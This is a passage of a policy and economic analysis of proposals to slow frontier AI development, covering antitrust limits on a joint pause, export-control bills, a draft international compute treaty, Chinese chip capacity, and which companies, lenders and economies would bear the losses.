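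Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product. His reluctance matters because Meta trains models in its own datacenters, where no cloud provider could enforce an agreement.

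The suppliers were more guarded. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but also wanted open models to thrive and didn't want a small group of companies to be in control. Jensen Huang of Nvidia didn't respond at first. The week before, he had accused AI companies of stressing security problems to sell security products.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. China has some reason for that suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips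 and chipmaking equipment to China.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. He called their request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. But such an agreement may be illegal without an exemption.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including bare agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts could treat a joint pause this way, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

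Safety might not be a defence even if a court weighed the benefits. An association of engineers banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected the public from dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition gives better results.

A developer that pauses on its own runs little legal risk because it makes no agreement, but its rivals can overtake it. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months, but no developer did. A pause that rivals could trust would need firm commitments, notifications, verification and penalties. Felstead points out that these features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement existed.

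Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still hold back another company's product. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and that existing law protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect.

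Technical cooperation has its own dangers. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required.

Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. That seems right for outside evaluators, since their presence doesn't limit any company's output, but it is much harder to defend for a shared cap on training compute.

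A joint slowdown by chip companies would carry even more antitrust risk. If Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed to ship fewer AI chips, prices would probably rise and the three would look like an ordinary cartel.

Developers have a motive for a joint pause. They could keep selling their current models and delay paying for the next training run without worrying about being overtaken. Nvidia and the cloud companies would gain nothing comparable. They might tolerate a waiting period between models, since developers would still want chips to serve customers, but a cap on total computing power would directly reduce their sales. Any voluntary slowdown is therefore likely to come from developers and not restrict chip deliveries. It would most likely fail because one large developer refused to join or secretly broke its promise, and the others then resumed training new models.

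### One government acting by law

A law would solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit aren't conspiring. It would also cover developers that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as saying that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective way to slow down. It objects that start-ups couldn't afford to comply, which would protect Anthropic from competition. Exempting developers below a high compute threshold would address much of that objection.

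To enforce a limit on AI training, the US government would need the power to make cloud providers report large training runs, and the power to put inspectors or evaluators inside companies that own their datacenters. It has neither power over domestic training today. Congress has put far more effort into keeping chips from China than into creating these powers.

The AI Overwatch Act is one of the chip bills headed for the annual defence package. As introduced in the House, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Congress could then block the export licence by enacting a joint resolution, as Kasanmascheff explains. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

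Blocking a licence would be difficult. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the president's own Commerce Department would have approved the sale. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Even if they all voted to override, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, all within 30 days. Lawmakers could probably use the notice more effectively to embarrass the administration before a sale.

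Even a successful veto of a Chinese order would only leave more chips for American developers. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have explicitly given American companies priority over Chinese buyers. According to Eastland, Nvidia led the campaign that got it removed from last year's defence package.

Until January 2029, a law to slow American AI developers would probably need Trump's signature, and he has already rejected the idea. If such a law passed anyway, foreign competition would be the most likely reason for it to fail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

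#### What ASML shows about pressure on allies

A single government also needs help from countries that hold other control points. ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV scanners, is the best test of how much pressure the United States can put on an ally. The Netherlands restricted sales of some of ASML's older machines to China only in September 2023, 11 months after the United States imposed its own controls in October 2022. ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

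Congress now wants to threaten allied equipment makers more strongly. According to Townhall, the MATCH Act, which is also headed for the defence package, would press them to adopt restrictions like the American ones or face wider American controls. Persuasion has probably not worked well, since lawmakers would otherwise have little need for the bill.

The United States therefore seems able to influence ASML, but only slowly and incompletely, even when the aim is to deny machines to a shared rival. A worldwide slowdown would require far more from the Dutch government. ASML would have to sell fewer machines to its main customers, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and the Netherlands would get no security advantage over China in return.

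### Several governments acting by treaty

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training and research, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

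| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of older models with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
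| Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is about three times the treaty's ceiling. Biden's reporting threshold was 100 times the ceiling.

The cluster limit is low enough that a prohibited training run on an unmonitored cluster would take impractically long. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit calculations at half their top speed would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so someone could do a little training unnoticed, but reaching 10^24 would take about two years. The cluster limit also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, which five of Nvidia's current Rubin chips would exceed.

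Better algorithms would soon make these numbers outdated. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After three years, 16 chips could do the work of 432, and the two-year run would take 27 days. They therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This seems feasible only because so few people, probably tens of thousands at most, have the necessary skills.

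#### Finding and gathering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, register it and move it to a declared facility if necessary. Large datacenters could stay where they are, under their present owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger site and use it over the internet.

Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find datacenters with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. So 120 days seems optimistic for the smaller sites. They also consider giving the largest datacenters 10 days and those above 10,000 chips another 30, though a staged approach would give states more chances to hide chips.

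New chips would be easier to control because few companies make them. Inspectors would follow production from the foundries and memory makers through packaging to installation, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap the number of chips made each year. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, probably couldn't join as a state, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement that could serve as a model.

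#### Where the treaty could fail

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They expect the main threats to a signed treaty to be countries that stay outside it and secret projects inside member states. The chips would still exist, so a country that withdrew could start a large training run quickly.

The voting rules also weaken the treaty, because the United States and China would each have a veto. The treaty's director could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Because algorithms improve every year, either country could gradually loosen the treaty by refusing to lower the thresholds.

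The draft treaty mostly restricts training and lets people run existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that this wouldn't be enough once AI could do much of the work of AI research, because governments would then have to control inference too. The 2026 data from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI is already doing much of this work. A treaty signed now would need to limit what research agents do inside monitored datacenters, which is much harder to check than the size of a training run.

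Amodei suggests a less drastic treaty, an international speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares it with the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The first SALT treaty froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites can't measure how fast AI improves itself, so Amodei's limit would need inspectors deep inside each country's AI companies, even though it would restrict countries less.

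### Would Chinese chips fill the gap?

The main objection to a slowdown that leaves China out is that China makes its own chips. If American suppliers sold less, Chinese developers could carry on with Huawei's chips, and other countries might start buying them too. Townhall argues that export controls have already sped up this shift by giving Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives, and that they have cost American companies sales that would have paid for research.

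Controls very likely helped Huawei, whose shipments in China nearly doubled in a year. But in late 2025 Nvidia shipped roughly 20 times as much AI computing power as Huawei. If Huawei's shipments kept nearly doubling each year, it would need nearly five years to match what Nvidia was shipping then, or a little over three if each chip also improved by 35% a year. It would also need enough high-bandwidth memory to sustain that growth.

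The largest datacenters show a similar gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips, and Huawei's best chips do less computing per unit of energy.

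Chinese developers also depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If those companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Delaying only the public release of new models could preserve or even widen the American lead, though capabilities inside the companies would grow just as fast.

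Limits on compute would reduce the American lead more, but perhaps by less than people expect. If effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year, a developer that halves its training compute once falls behind by about three and a half months, as long as it doesn't cut the compute it uses for experiments. That would erase about half of the American lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace. The United States could probably make one such cut safely without an agreement with China, but not a second.

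## Who would pay for a slowdown

The cost of a deliberate slowdown depends on what it restricts. There are four main options:

- A pause in frontier training stops developers from training their next models for a set time, while they go on running the current ones.
- A cap on training compute limits how much computing power a training run may use, for as long as the cap lasts.
- A halt to new datacenters prevents further construction but leaves existing sites running.
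- A cut in chip production reduces the number of new AI chips, wherever their buyers planned to install them.

| Shock | Loses first | Loses later if it continues | Might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in frontier training | The leading developers, which still have to pay for reserved chips | Their investors and cloud providers | Developers that are behind |
| Cap on training compute | Developers, and neoclouds whose customers can leave | Nvidia and its suppliers | Other renters, if prices fall |
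| Halt to new datacenters | Construction workers, equipment suppliers and lenders to unfinished sites | Nvidia, TSMC and memory makers | Owners of finished datacenters |
| Cut in chip production | TSMC, memory makers and developers that need more chips | Owners of new buildings with no chips to put in them | Owners of existing chips, and buyers of ordinary memory |

### Limits on training

A pause of a few months would cost suppliers very little. The largest developers have reserved much of their computing power under contracts they can't easily leave, and they could use that computing power to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Cloud companies would collect the same payments and could keep repaying their own loans. Chip designers, foundries and memory makers take orders so far ahead that their sales would barely change, and construction crews would keep working. A longer pause would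 hurt the developers more, because they borrow and spend on the assumption that their next models will earn more than the current ones.

A lasting cap is a greater threat to chip sales. 艾 argues that slower progress in models would give companies less reason to buy each new generation of chips or rush to build gigawatt-sized clusters.

A cap on the largest training runs would directly affect only part of the demand for chips. Final training runs probably use less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, and customers and experiments use the rest. If demand for everything else kept growing fourfold a year, it would fill that quarter in about two and a half months. A cap that also covered experiments would leave far more chips idle.

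Bloomberg's analysts expect slower frontier development to have little effect on AI chip revenue in 2026 and 2027, according to *AI放緩誰先遭殃？* (張詠晴, 2026). Safety work would use some of the capacity freed by a slowdown, because developers would need computing power to test models for dangerous behaviour, train them further and monitor them around the clock. Nobody knows how much this would take, so growing use by customers is the better reason to expect demand to hold up.

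Even so, some training sites could lose value. About 70% of new American datacenter capacity is in rural areas, where land and electricity are cheap. Analysts at Bernstein think CoreWeave is especially exposed because 74% of the power it has contracted for future use is rural, too far from users for services that must respond instantly. The distance could matter for live voice conversations, but it seems a much smaller problem for written answers and research agents, since 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre adds only about 10 milliseconds to a round trip.

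### How markets reacted in September 2026

After Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 5.86% in one day of trading. Nvidia lost 3.3%, while Micron, Intel and the storage company SanDisk each lost about 5%. Shares in security companies rose sharply, with CrowdStrike gaining 13.8%.

Most of the decline in chip shares that autumn was unrelated to the essay. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) reported the day after the essay appeared that chip shares had already fallen 14% since June. Later that month the index was 19% below its June peak, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Investors had spent the summer worrying about rising interest rates and whether AI spending would pay off.

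Billy Leung of the investment firm Global X told Burgess and colleagues that the chief executives' agreement didn't change spending on chips and power. A slower pace might even help companies earn money from what they had already built. According to The Business Times' *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*, Bank of America's analysts pointed out that memory prices, a good sign of demand, hadn't changed. But Anthony Saglimbene of Ameriprise told Bloomberg that slower AI development would probably mean less capital spending and lower profit expectations for the whole industry.

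The optimists have the better case for a pause or a narrow cap on training. Their argument doesn't apply to a halt in construction or a production cut, because high demand can't turn into sales when the law forbids the supply. The share prices are also weak evidence about those policies, since investors may have thought no slowdown would happen.

### A halt to new datacenters

Construction workers would lose jobs or hours almost at once and would struggle to find similar work. Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that American spending on nonresidential construction other than datacenters and power has fallen 13% in a year, and spending on factories has fallen 22%. Far fewer local jobs would be lost permanently, because a finished datacenter provides almost none, as Krugman notes in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*.

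Lenders to unfinished sites would also lose money early. In the March draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, including $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply. Loans typically cover 70% to 80% of that $2.6 billion. If lenders had advanced 75%, or $1.95 billion, when the government halted construction, and the unfinished site sold for $1.3 billion, the owners would lose their entire $650 million investment and the lenders would lose another $650 million.

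Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus might not help in a halt. It covers each building only once that building is ready for use, and the first won't be covered until Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). A halt before then would spare Nvidia up to $105 billion of exposure but leave SB Energy and its lenders with buildings that no tenant could use.

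Chip companies would lose sales more slowly than datacenter builders. Hyperscalers could still replace old chips at existing sites, and would have a strong reason to, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would keep that part of their market, but they would lose sales to datacenters that never open, which make up most of the growth they are now planning for.

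A slowdown could benefit owners of finished datacenters by raising rents, which AI developers and their customers would pay. Shortly before CoreWeave's November results, Brett Knoblauch of Cantor Fitzgerald argued that slower construction would raise the value of the capacity CoreWeave already rents out, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026). Scarcity has already raised rents. CoreWeave says those for its older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter, as Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports.

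### A cut in chip production

A production cap might hurt chip designers less than it first appears to. If Nvidia sold 20% fewer chips but charged 25% more for each, its revenue would stay the same. Nvidia has held its prices down during the shortage, so it probably has room to raise them. A legal cap on the whole industry would give Nvidia some of the benefits of a cartel without the antitrust risk.

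The companies' shares of that gain would depend on where the cap applied. If a government limited the wafers TSMC could make for AI chips, designers would bid against each other for them and TSMC could charge more. If it limited finished chips instead, Nvidia would have the stronger position, and TSMC would have to fill its most advanced lines with phone or laptop processors that earn less.

Memory makers could switch wafers from HBM to ordinary memory. Each wafer yields about three times as much ordinary memory as HBM, so even a modest switch would add a lot of supply. Prices would fall, which would help laptop and phone makers but hurt the memory makers, which are spending record amounts on new factories. A halt to datacenter building would probably be worse for them, because datacenters also buy a great deal of ordinary memory for their servers, and there would be fewer buyers for the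 added supply.

A slowdown would make the chips that hyperscalers own more valuable, but they have also signed leases for many buildings that would stand partly empty. Their lenders' loans against working chips would become safer, while loans against new buildings would become riskier. Construction workers would keep their jobs until companies gave up on filling the sites.

### A chain of promises to pay

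Contracts determine who takes a loss first. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Amazon and Google. The cloud companies owe money to landlords, energy suppliers and chip designers, and Nvidia owes money to memory makers. The loss moves along this chain until it reaches a company that can't pay.

Nvidia's supply commitments of $390 billion are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. They fall due over several years, as Tom's Hardware reports:

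| Nvidia's fiscal year | Purchases due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

Nvidia has promised to buy roughly the supplies it would need to meet its own sales forecast. Analysts expected revenue of about $410 billion for fiscal 2027, and Nvidia forecasts 75% growth the year after, which would bring revenue to nearly $720 billion. At its expected profit margin, the chips would cost about $200 billion to make, roughly matching its purchase commitments. If sales were 25% below forecast, Nvidia would have about $50 billion of supplies it didn't need. That is less than its profit in the latest quarter, so Nvidia could bear the loss for a year, though several such years would be harder to absorb.

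Nvidia has already taken a smaller loss of this kind because of a government restriction. When the United States began requiring licences to sell its H20 chip to China in 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchases it could no longer use, according to an account of its filings in *Wiki/Primary documents*.

In a slowdown, the deposits and minimum prices in memory makers' contracts would limit their losses at first. But a new factory has to earn money for much longer than those contracts last. If customers didn't renew, the memory makers would have paid for capacity that nobody wanted.

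Cloud companies report the spending their customers have committed to as a backlog. Microsoft's was $678 billion at the end of June, and Google Cloud's was $514 billion, according to a sample financial analysis in *FinanceHarness* (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have themselves made larger commitments, totaling almost $2.4 trillion, for things such as leases and energy, according to NDTV.

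A backlog protects a cloud provider from only some kinds of slowdown. CoreWeave (2026) reports a backlog of $132.5 billion, about ten times its expected revenue for the year, but that revenue depends on CoreWeave delivering the service and keeping it available. Under its take-or-pay contracts, a customer that no longer wants to train models must still pay. But if a halt kept CoreWeave from opening a datacenter, it couldn't bill customers for the service that datacenter was meant to provide.

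### A $10 billion cluster

A hypothetical neocloud shows how much the terms matter. It buys a $10 billion cluster, borrowing $7 billion at 9%, and writes the cluster off over five years. In the first year, it records $2 billion of depreciation and $630 million of interest, a total of $2.63 billion before electricity, staff and repairs.

Lenders care more about cash. If the neocloud repays the loan in equal instalments over five years, it owes about $1.8 billion a year. Fully rented, the cluster earns $3.5 billion and costs $400 million to run. The table compares a customer that has to pay for the full term with one that can leave.

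| First year | Income | Running costs | Profit or loss | Cash left after loan payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has to pay | $3.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.47 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Customer leaves, and half the cluster finds new renters at 20% less | $1.4 billion | $0.3 billion | −$1.53 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Customer leaves, and all of it finds new renters at 30% more | $4.55 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.52 billion | $2.35 billion |

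A broad cap on training or a collapse in demand for AI could cause the second case, and a production cut could cause the third. A neocloud with short contracts would therefore lose most in the second case and gain most in the third, while one with long contracts would be safer but couldn't raise its rents. If a halt delayed the cluster's opening by a year, either neocloud would owe $1.8 billion and have no income.

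The customer's promise is also only as reliable as its finances. A developer that had to pay for idle chips while its growth slowed might ask to renegotiate, and the neocloud would probably agree if the alternative were bankruptcy.

CoreWeave could hardly afford such a concession. Its debt was near $47 billion in November, and its third-quarter interest costs of $846 million were four times its operating income. It expects interest costs of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). It also expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits from customers within three months. These reduce its need to borrow, but customers could lose money if CoreWeave fails to deliver.

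### What economists expect

Estimates of how much the American economy depends on AI investment vary widely, largely because so much of the equipment is imported. Bloomberg Economics attributes about half of the past year's roughly 2% growth to AI. Barclays puts the share at a quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in sofokleous10.gr's *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026). Jonathan Millar of Barclays estimates that datacenter construction, net of imports, added about half a percentage point to growth, according to World Journal's *學者警告：AI泡沫若破 基建停擺恐衝擊台廠*.

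Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the boom has added to the level of American output. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on datacenters and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes 75% of the extra spending went to imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. Rising share prices also encouraged people to spend more, which brought the total effect to about 0.6% of GDP.

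In Furman's model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second if both the construction boom and the gains in AI shares disappeared. He thinks that even a 30% fall in share prices together with a complete halt to datacenter construction wouldn't be enough to cause a recession, according to Sky News Arabia. In his simulation, the Federal Reserve responds to weaker growth by cutting interest rates, which would help housing and other industries that rely on borrowing.

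Others expect much worse. Van Nieuwerburgh says the United States would basically be in a recession without datacenters, according to Columbia Business School's *Financial Risk Hiding Inside AI Boom*. That claim is hard to defend if three quarters of the investment goes to imports. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, thinks the bursting of an AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession and then years of high unemployment. He relies on the history of earlier bubbles, while Furman's model may not capture a panic. In a stress scenario from the rating agency Fitch, American shares fall 35% within six months and the economy shrinks by 1.5% in the second quarter of 2027, 艾 reports.

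#### Loan losses

The largest disagreement is about debt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that if the boom collapsed now, lenders would lose about $50 billion. If borrowing grows as he expects and the collapse happens about two years later, they could lose $2 trillion. Neither figure includes losses on shares.

Companies have already issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through leases, joint ventures and other structures that keep it off technology companies' balance sheets, and banks hold roughly half of it, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. The $50 billion estimate is less than 4% of that $1.4 trillion. Some projects have very little equity to absorb a loss. Meta's Hyperion campus has $27 billion of debt against about $30 billion of assets, so a 10% fall in the assets' value would wipe out the owners' share.

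Much of the remaining money comes from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* explains that pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most of the funds' capital. Retired people and students could therefore bear part of the loss. Banks also lend to the funds, and the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* warns that such links could spread losses to the banks if projects can't refinance.

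In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, Furman (2026) thinks a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis is unlikely. Many private credit funds have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of their own capital, whereas the firms with the riskiest assets before 2008 had borrowed 30 to 40 times their capital. Lenders also know they are taking a risk, as shown by the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default, which costs about 12% of the insured amount a year. But he calls the financial system the most likely place for a hidden serious problem, and the risk is growing as companies borrow more.

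#### Taiwan and South Korea

If most datacenter equipment comes from abroad, much of the loss from a slowdown will fall abroad too. Millar thinks a halt to datacenter construction could push Taiwan into a recession even if the United States avoided one. Krugman suggested in a November discussion with Furman that lower datacenter spending would mostly affect Taiwan and South Korea, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. A pause in AI training would do little harm to either economy, but a lasting cut in chip production could be worse for them than a construction halt, because it would directly limit one of their most profitable exports.

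#### A planned slowdown and a market bust

The forecasts by Krugman and Fitch and the loan losses Van Nieuwerburgh describes all concern a market bust. Furman's simulation partly does too, because it also removes the gains in AI shares. Millar's estimate comes closest to a planned halt in construction. Capital Economics offers a rough guide to a gentler slowdown, estimating that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off American growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026).

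In a bust, demand for computing power falls, chip rents drop and borrowers default. Under a construction halt or production cut, customers would still want computing power, so rents on existing chips would rise and loans against those chips would become safer. A government could also choose when the halt or cut begins and warn companies in advance.

The announcement could still cause a bust. Investors have priced AI shares for years of fast growth, and they would sell as soon as they believed a slowdown was coming, long before any company lost an order. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, uses the standard estimate that Americans cut their spending by two cents for each dollar they lose on shares. The companies in the S&P 500 index have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022. A $10 trillion fall would reduce spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. That would be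 a large drop for one year, but it probably wouldn't cause a recession in a healthy economy.

### Ways to share the losses

Phasing in a production cap would let existing contracts run out. If a cap announced now took effect in early 2028, about 70% of Nvidia's current supply commitments would already have come due, leaving $118 billion outstanding. Memory makers could leave some planned factories unbuilt, and construction workers would have time to find other projects.

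If a slowdown were phased in, companies might use the time before the final cap to buy as many chips as they could. Lenders' exposure would also grow if Van Nieuwerburgh is right about borrowing over the next two years. A phased slowdown would therefore need an early limit on new orders and loans. Phasing would also let AI advance further before the cap applied, which is a serious objection for anyone who thinks the danger is only a year away.

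New contract terms could spread a loss that would otherwise bankrupt one company. If a broad cap on training left the made-up neocloud's customer with chips it couldn't use, a clause could reduce the customer's payments to 60% of the original amount, or $2.1 billion a year. After running costs, the neocloud would have $1.7 billion a year, slightly too little for its loan payments. If the lender extended the loan from five years to seven, those payments would fall to about $1.4 billion a year, which the neocloud could afford. The customer would still pay for unused chips, and the lender would risk the chips wearing out before the loan ended. Companies could write such clauses into new contracts now, at little cost if no slowdown comes.

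Governments could also compensate those who lose, but they have limited money for it. American federal debt held by the public exceeds 100% of GDP, up from about 35% just before the 2008 crisis. Lenders have a weak claim to compensation, because many of them already charge high interest for the risk. Construction workers have a much stronger claim, as do ordinary electricity customers, who may have to pay for power lines that a utility built for a cancelled datacenter. Ohio's regulators approved a separate tariff for datacenters in July 2025 to address this problem, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

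Under a production cap, governments could fund some of the compensation by auctioning permits to make AI chips, as some already do with permits to emit carbon dioxide. If scarcity raised the price of a chip by $10,000, companies would pay up to that much for each permit, and 5 million permits would bring in as much as $50 billion. Owners of existing chips would keep their gains from the higher price unless a government taxed those gains separately.

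Who sold the permits would matter as much as the price. If the United States kept all the money, Taiwan and South Korea would lose exports and get nothing in return. If they could auction the permits for their own factories, they would have a reason to enforce the cap, which can't work without their cooperation.
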